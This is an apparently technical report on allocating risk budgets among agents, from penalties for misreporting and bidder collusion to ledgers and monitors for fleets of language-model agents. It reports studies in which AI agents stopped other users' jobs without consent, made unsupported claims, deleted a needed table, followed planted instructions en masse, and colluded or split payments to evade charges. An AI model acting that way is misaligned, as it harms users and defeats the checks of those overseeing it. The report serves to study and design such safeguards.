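The charge of V/ε_i becomes harder to apply as failures become rarer, because it grows as the reported probability ε_i shrinks. An agent that reports a 5% chance of running out of power owes 20 times V if it runs out. An agent that reports a 0.1% chance of losing an aircraft owes 1,000 times V if it loses one. At one in a billion, the standard for a catastrophic condition in an aircraft, the charge is a billion times V.

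Few agents could pay that. Suppose that an agent can pay at most W. If its true probability of failure is q_i, it expects to pay no more than q_iW, whatever it reports. Lying can therefore cost more than honesty only if

W > V/q_i.

An agent with a 4% chance of an overrun needs assets of more than 25V for the penalty to deter it at all from underreporting that chance. If it has exactly 25V, it expects to pay V whether it reports 4%, 1% or 0.01%. If the true chance is 0.1%, it needs more than 1,000V. The operator can demand a deposit of that size, but this would exclude most agents. It can also require insurance, which gives the insurer a financial reason to check the agent's figures, but the insurer has just as little evidence about rare failures. A computer program has no money of its own, so its owner has to be liable.

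The statistical test weakens in the same way. Exposing an agent that reports 0.1% when its true probability is 0.025% takes over 10,000 auctions, compared with about 270 for a robot that reports 4% instead of 1%. The operator may have replaced the agent several times before 10,000 auctions have taken place.

When failures are too rare to count, the operator can check the measurements behind the reported figure. Suppose the tanker reports a height error of σ = 10 metres when the real value is 12. Its risk is about five times its share, yet it may fly for months without an accident. But 100 independent height measurements from ordinary flights give an estimate of σ with a standard error of about 0.9 metres, which is enough to expose the difference. The check doesn't cover rare extreme errors, but it does prevent the agent from choosing a convenient σ.

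Collusion defeats a VCG payment even when every agent can afford it. Suppose agent 1 has a plan worth 10 that needs the whole 1% budget, while agents 2 and 3 each have a plan worth 3 that needs 0.5%. If all three are honest, agent 1 wins, because 10 is more than 3 + 3. If agents 2 and 3 agree to claim 10 each, they win by 20 to 10. Agent 2's payment is the amount of claimed value the others lose because it takes part. Without agent 2, the others would get 10, from either agent 1 or agent 3. With agent 2, they still get 10, from agent 3's claim. Agent 2 therefore pays nothing, and neither does agent 3, by the same reasoning. Together they gain 6, while the group as a whole loses 4.

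Neither agent could have done this alone. If agent 2 claimed 10 and agent 3 stayed honest, they would win with a combined claim of 13, but agent 2 would owe 10 − 3 = 7 for a plan worth 3. An operator can therefore reduce the danger by keeping agents with different owners from coordinating their bids, and by treating agents with the same owner as one bidder.

### Changing how risk is measured

An agent that calculates its own risk can also get around a limit by adopting a more favourable model, without reporting a false number. A 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations describes a case at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits and had built up large positions in credit derivatives. In January 2012 the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit of $125 million for four days in a row. The bank temporarily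 raised the limit to $140 million. At the end of the month the office switched to a new model, which cut its own value at risk from $132 million to $66 million.

The new model ended the breach, but the positions kept growing. The derivatives portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion over the first quarter of 2012 and eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. The bank later found that the new model contained calculation errors and relied on manual data entry, and it went back to the old model in May.

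The office had begun work on the new model in 2011, before the breach, and its staff believed that the old one overstated risk, so the switch wasn't simply dishonest. But the traders' own unit had developed the model that measured their compliance, and it pressed for the model's approval while over the limit. Honest people in that position may well look harder for errors that overstate their risk than for errors that understate it.

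The same manoeuvre would do more damage under a chance constraint. If value at risk grows in proportion to the size of a position, halving the measured figure lets a trader double the position, which doubles the true value at risk. An aircraft with a share of 0.1% has to keep 3.09 standard deviations (σ) away from danger. If its owner adopts a model that halves the estimated σ, the aircraft is allowed to halve its clearance. It is then 1.55 true standard deviations away, and its risk is about 6%, sixty times its share.

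An operator can guard against this by choosing the risk model or by giving the choice to someone who gains nothing from a lower figure. When a better model becomes available, the operator can run both models for a time and apply the higher figure. Errors in a model take longer to detect when it measures rarer events. Losses should exceed a daily 95% value at risk on one day in twenty. If the model's figure is half the true one and losses are normally distributed, they exceed it on about one day in five, which the operator can notice within a few months. A model of failures that should happen once in a thousand missions can be badly wrong for years before anyone can tell.

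### Do language-model agents game their shares?

The best recent evidence on language-model agents that compete for a shared budget shows mostly poor coordination. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator agent that served every user with teams in which each agent served a different user. In one task, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent running jobs on a shared overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The budget was too small for all the jobs, so the agents had to decide which ones mattered most.

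Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. One reason was that many agents in large teams did nothing, which is unlikely behavior for agents trying to grab the largest possible share. The proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Teams also spent tokens on jobs they never finished.

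Some agents took resources from others. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never. Yet runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. This is consistent with agents cutting less valuable work, though the affected users had reason to object.

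The study's closest evidence of misreporting comes from a task in which personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. Paliskara and colleagues found that agents made claims about people that the agents' information didn't support in 58% of runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5. Opus 5 also judged which claims were unsupported, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones. They also didn't establish that these claims caused the teams' poor results, or that agents made them to get more for their own users.

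A simpler failure explains much of the result in that task. One user in each group had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs. The researchers reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the final order then reflected the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% when rerun without the check.

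In the token task, teams of four and eight agents outperformed the coordinator when they were given a lead agent told to rank jobs by value. Paying agents to report truthfully would not have fixed either problem, because they needed to read what others had already told them and to have someone set priorities.

Agents can also misuse a shared resource because they all reason alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. Groups using a model called Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average when the agents received no number in their instructions, 5.12 when all nine received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. Different numbers helped each group divide its requests better but barely changed the total requests for the main option, A, which agents chose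 158 times out of 216 with different numbers and 160 times with shared ones. Another model, Haiku, chose A every time, whatever numbers it received.

These experiments divided tokens, bookings and jobs, and the comparison of teams with coordinators used no formula that rewarded an agent for overstating its needs. They therefore don't establish how the same models would behave if reporting a higher need brought a larger share of a risk budget. An operator can test this by giving each agent a known need, letting it report that need to the allocator, and comparing reports when exaggerating increases the agent's share with reports when it doesn't.

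## Can a joint budget govern a fleet of language-model agents?

Engineers can convert an aircraft's share of the risk budget into a clearance in metres because they know how its position errors are distributed. Nobody has a comparable formula for a language-model agent. Reid and colleagues report that researchers often don't agree on how to characterise a single agent's failures or how to estimate how often they occur. They also note that language models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt's wording, so a failure rate measured with one set of instructions may not hold for another.

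A language-model agent has no fixed list of ways to fail. If it is allowed to send messages, place orders and delete files, it can do harm through any of these actions, and there is no obvious common unit for measuring the harm from a deleted database and a leaked customer list. Agents that share a model, a prompt or a news feed are also likely to act on the same information at the same moment, as when fifty purchasing agents all respond to one price alert.

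Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore budget money at risk instead of failure probability, in a shared ledger that they call the irreversibility budget.

### Charging for the loss that remains

The ledger charges each action the 95th percentile of its unrecovered loss. In the purchasing example, the owner recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but in the worst 5% of cases loses at least 52% of it. A $15,000 order therefore costs the owner $3,750 on average but uses up $7,800 of the budget.

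Before an order goes ahead, the ledger checks the balances of the agent, its workflow and the owner. Suppose these are $10,000, $6,000 and $90,000. The ledger refuses the $7,800 charge because it exceeds the workflow's balance. If all three balances are large enough, the ledger reserves the charge in all of them in a single step, so two agents can't claim the same money.

The agent does not set the charge for its actions. A registry identifies the type of action from the tool, the request and the receipt that later confirms what happened. If the type is unclear, the registry applies the highest charge among the matching types. An authorized person can still approve a refused action, but the extra exposure then goes into a separate, recorded allowance.

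Mohammadi and Bindschaedler distinguish two guarantees. The first is that the ledger keeps the sum of the charges within the limit. The second is that the actual loss also stays within the limit, which depends on the charges being right.

### A simulated fleet of buyers

The simulation covers a trading day of 1,000 steps. Each of the 50 agents has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order at each step, which rises to 5% for 50 steps after a shared alert. On average, the agents propose about 24 orders outside this burst and 125 during it, and the median order is worth about $15,000. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler compared individual limits (the $50,000 cap and a restriction on how often an agent could buy) with a ledger whose limit equalled the owner's $250,000 tolerance.

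With the individual limits the fleet exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, and with the ledger it never did. The gap widened as the fleet grew:

| Agents | Average loss with individual limits | Average loss with the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | within the tolerance | about 0.48 times the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times the tolerance | about 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | about 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | about 0.48 times |

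Much of this follows from arithmetic. The number of orders grows with the number of agents while the tolerance stays fixed. The 0.48 arises because the charges leave room in the budget for 32 orders of $15,000, which together lose $120,000 on average, or 48% of the tolerance. If the losses are independent, their total has a standard deviation of only about $12,000, so the $250,000 tolerance is more than ten standard deviations above the average. The margin is this large because the ledger charges every order as if it will go badly, and independent orders rarely all go badly.

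Stopping the fleet once losses appeared worked less well. A circuit breaker halted all buying when the observed loss reached the tolerance. The final loss was 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker detected losses instantly, and 2.2 times when it detected them 50 steps late. By the time buying stopped, the agents had placed orders that nobody could undo.

### The cost in refused work

When its limit equaled the tolerance, the ledger let through all the routine orders before the burst but only 14% of the orders during it. Many of the refused orders may have been worth placing, since the alert made buying sensible. The burst also used up the budget, so routine orders afterwards had to wait until the next period. Halving the limit still let through 93% of routine orders. Doubling the limit let through more of the burst's orders, but the fleet then exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs.

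Human approval recovered some of the lost work. When an authority could approve up to 50 refused actions per period, 93% of the orders after the burst went ahead, but exposure rose by $75,000. The study doesn't count approved exposure as an overrun, so an owner who cares about total exposure has to add it back.

A single misbehaving workflow can also exhaust the budget and stop all the others. With one common balance, a well-behaved workflow completed only 48% of its work. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler gave workflows their own sub-budgets, set at 60% of the total, the figure rose to 89%. Unlike fixed shares, sub-budgets can add up to more than the owner's limit, because the ledger still checks the owner's balance. This lets workflows use budget that others leave unspent.

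### When the charges are wrong

The ledger's good results depend on correct charges. When colluding agents got final transfers recorded as refundable, they moved about $1.0 million and the fleet overran its tolerance in 77% of runs. The registry exists to prevent this, so the owner has to trust the registry and everyone who maintains it as much as it trusts the ledger.

Honest mistakes in the charges matter too. When charges were half their correct level, the fleet exceeded its risk budget in 32% of runs. When they were four times too high, only 5% of the proposed work, measured by value, went ahead. It is better to err on the high side, because an owner soon notices that work has stopped but gets no warning when charges are too low.

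Charges that are correct on an ordinary day can be too low during a burst. In one test, the shared alert also lowered the average recovery from 75% to 25%, as might happen if every buyer tried to cancel at once. The fleet then overran in 59% of runs while the ledger showed it within its limit. In a simplified calculation with 32 orders of $15,000 each, an order placed during the burst loses $11,250 on average instead of $3,750, so the total loss exceeds $250,000 once 18 of the orders come from the burst. The ledger admits about 14% of the 125 burst orders, which is 17 or 18, so the fleet should overrun in roughly half the runs.

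Raising the charges in response to a burst solves the overrun problem only if the increase comes almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, the fleet still overran its budget in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than leaving the charges unchanged. The agents propose about 2.5 orders per step during the burst, so they use up the budget, which has room for 17 or 18 orders, in about seven steps.

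### Do real agents react together?

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler built the shared alert into their simulation, so they looked for similar behaviour in 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of tool-using agents, τ-bench and AgentDojo. In τ-bench, they compared repeated attempts at 165 tasks. The external action an agent took, such as a payment or a deletion, depended on the task far more than it would if agents acted independently.

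In AgentDojo, an attacker plants instructions in material that agents read while doing different jobs. The researchers examined 35 of these instructions, each with at least 20 runs. On average, an instruction led 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same external action, which would be 42 agents in a fleet of 50. The lowest rate for any instruction was 48%.

The researchers assembled these "fleets" afterwards from separate runs. No agents acted at the same time or shared a budget, and the records cover actions, not losses. Even so, if 50 agents read the same material, their owner can't treat them as 50 independent risks.

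### Budgets for one agent, one system or one action

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also divides a budget, but over the steps of a single agent's job. The agent gets one budget of points for the whole job. Before each step, a program generates several possible outcomes of the proposed action and scores them using fixed rules and a language model. It then averages the scores of the worst outcomes, giving the most weight to the highest scores, and compares the result with the remaining budget.

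Suppose the budget is 20 points and the agent has used 14. It proposes an action that usually uses 1 point but averages 9 in its worst sampled outcomes. Only 6 points remain, so the program rejects the action and has the agent choose another. After several failed attempts, the program ends the job with a safe reply. If an action goes ahead, the program deducts only the points it actually used.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on three agent-safety benchmarks. On one of them, Agent Security Bench, it lowered the average attack success rate across four models from 77% to 45% for attacks in the user's request, and from 49% to 30% for attacks hidden in material the agent reads. Performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Without the shared budget, the two rates were 85.5% and 55%, so the budget is essential to the method.

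The method assumes that the scores reflect real harm and that the sampled outcomes include the dangerous ones. An outcome with a probability of 0.1% appears among 20 samples only 2% of the time. An attack success rate leaves out how often attacks occur and any failures that happen without an attack, so it is not a failure probability.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, do divide a probability. Their system watches an AI system's behaviour and infers how much risk comes from its data, its hardware and its models. Each of these components has its own limit on risk, and S is the permitted probability that any component exceeds its limit at any of the next T steps. With an equal split, each component receives

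S/(3T)

per step, and the union bound keeps the total within S. For S = 1% and 100 steps, each share is one in 30,000.

The proof assumes that the system's probability estimates are too low by at most a known margin, which the operator subtracts from every share. In this example, a margin of 0.0033 percentage points uses up the whole share. Dividing 1% among 50 agents over 1,000 steps would give each agent a share of one in five million per step, and nobody can estimate an agent's behaviour that precisely. The proof also assumes that some available intervention can keep the estimates low enough. Banerjee and Raju illustrate the method with invented figures for a medical assistant and haven't tested it on large AI systems or benchmark data.

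*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) treats each action like a small insurance policy. A program estimates how much more the action could lose than a safe alternative, such as saving a draft for approval, and sets that amount aside from a limited fund. If the fund can't cover it, the program carries out the alternative or refers the action to a person. Several agents can draw on one fund, but in Chen's tests each agent's run had its own fund.

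Chen replayed recorded actions in database work, retail and air travel, and simulated customer refunds. Releasing half of the authority that agents requested took a fund of between 289 units, for refunds, and 6,457, for databases. In a small live test, three models each did two database tasks five times. A fund of 500 units prevented losses in all 30 runs, because each harmful action needed more than that. With 6,500 units, two models deleted a still-needed table in every run, and the third did so in two of five. The program checks only whether the fund can cover an action, so a large enough fund lets mistakes through.

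Chen also found that splitting an action could avoid the reserve requirement. A $500 refund required a reserve of 675 units, but ten $50 coupons required none. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, had already derived a result against gains from splitting within one account. In practice, though, the program has to detect that the smaller payments are related. The corrected version adds up related payments before it releases any of them.

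### Turning money into a failure probability

Chen's guarantee can turn a money budget into a bound on the probability of failure, where failure means a total loss above the money limit. T is the largest number of actions the fund can admit. If each action's loss exceeds its reserve with probability at most S/T, then by the union bound, the probability that any loss exceeds its reserve is at most S. If none does, the total loss is no more than the total reserve, which is within the limit. The group therefore fails with probability at most S, even if the losses are linked. Chen has not yet checked on fresh data whether the reserves meet the S/T condition.

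The charges in the irreversibility budget are too low for this argument. Each of the 32 orders can have a 5% chance of exceeding its charge, and these chances sum to 160%, so the sum puts no limit on the chance that at least one order does. Even if the losses are linked, their average gives a weak limit, since a loss that averages $120,000 can reach $250,000 at most 48% of the time. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that a business's tolerance for loss doesn't translate directly into a budget for charges.

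A stronger guarantee means admitting fewer orders. Using the simulation's distribution of recoveries on an ordinary day, the choices for $15,000 orders are:

| Charge per order | Orders that fit | Highest chance of overrunning if losses may be linked |
|---|---|---|
| $7,800 (95th percentile) | 32 | 48% |
| $11,870 (99.95th percentile) | 21 | 1% |
| $15,000 (full price) | 16 | 0% |

Giving up a third of the orders seems reasonable for a limit of 1%. However, the estimate of the 99.95th percentile loss has to be right on bad days too, and when most of the money is unrecoverable, that loss is close to the full price of an order. The percentile is also hard to measure because, without a formula for the losses, an owner needs about 6,000 independent orders to be 95% confident that the largest loss among them reaches it.

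Charging the full price of an order avoids the estimate, as long as the loss on the order can't exceed that price. Many other actions, such as deleting a database or leaking a customer list, have no such limit. For these, the owner has to decide what counts as a failure and estimate its probability directly.

### How many trials would verify a small share?

If an agent fails with probability δ in each trial, it completes n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/δ, the number of clean trials needed to show with 95% confidence that the agent keeps to a share of δ. For 50 agents with equal shares:

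| Joint risk budget S | Share of each agent | Clean trials per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.002% | 150,000 |

The test also rejects many agents that are safe enough. An agent whose true failure rate is half its share passes only 22% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, an agent needs a failure rate of about 1/28 of its share. For a share of 0.02%, allowing one failure in about 24,000 trials raises the first agent's chance of passing to only 31%.

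Testing the whole fleet together is more efficient than testing each agent separately. For S = 1%, 300 fleet runs without a system failure are enough to verify the budget. They involve 15,000 individual agent runs, the number needed to verify one agent's share alone. Fleet runs also capture linked failures and the effects of agents on one another, but they don't show whether each agent keeps to its own share. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's 300 runs without an overrun are this kind of evidence. By their calculation, the chance of an overrun is at most 1.3%, and that bound applies only to the simulated conditions.

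Repeated runs of the same tasks provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. If an owner runs 100 tasks 150 times each, and the results of runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.1, the 15,000 trials are equivalent to about 940 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of agents. That is enough to verify a share of about 0.3%, while 15,000 independent trials could verify 0.02%. A new model or a reworded prompt can make even this evidence out of date.

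Rare triggers are easier to handle if their contribution to the joint risk is written as r × f, where r is the probability that a trigger reaches the fleet during a mission and f is the probability that the fleet then fails. The owner can measure f with relatively few trials by planting triggers, because failures are then common. If one agent's mistake is enough to cause a system failure, the trace study suggests that f could be close to 1. A joint budget of 0.1% would then require r to be below about 0.1%. Laboratory trials cannot establish r, because it depends on what the agents encounter in use and an attacker can raise it at will.
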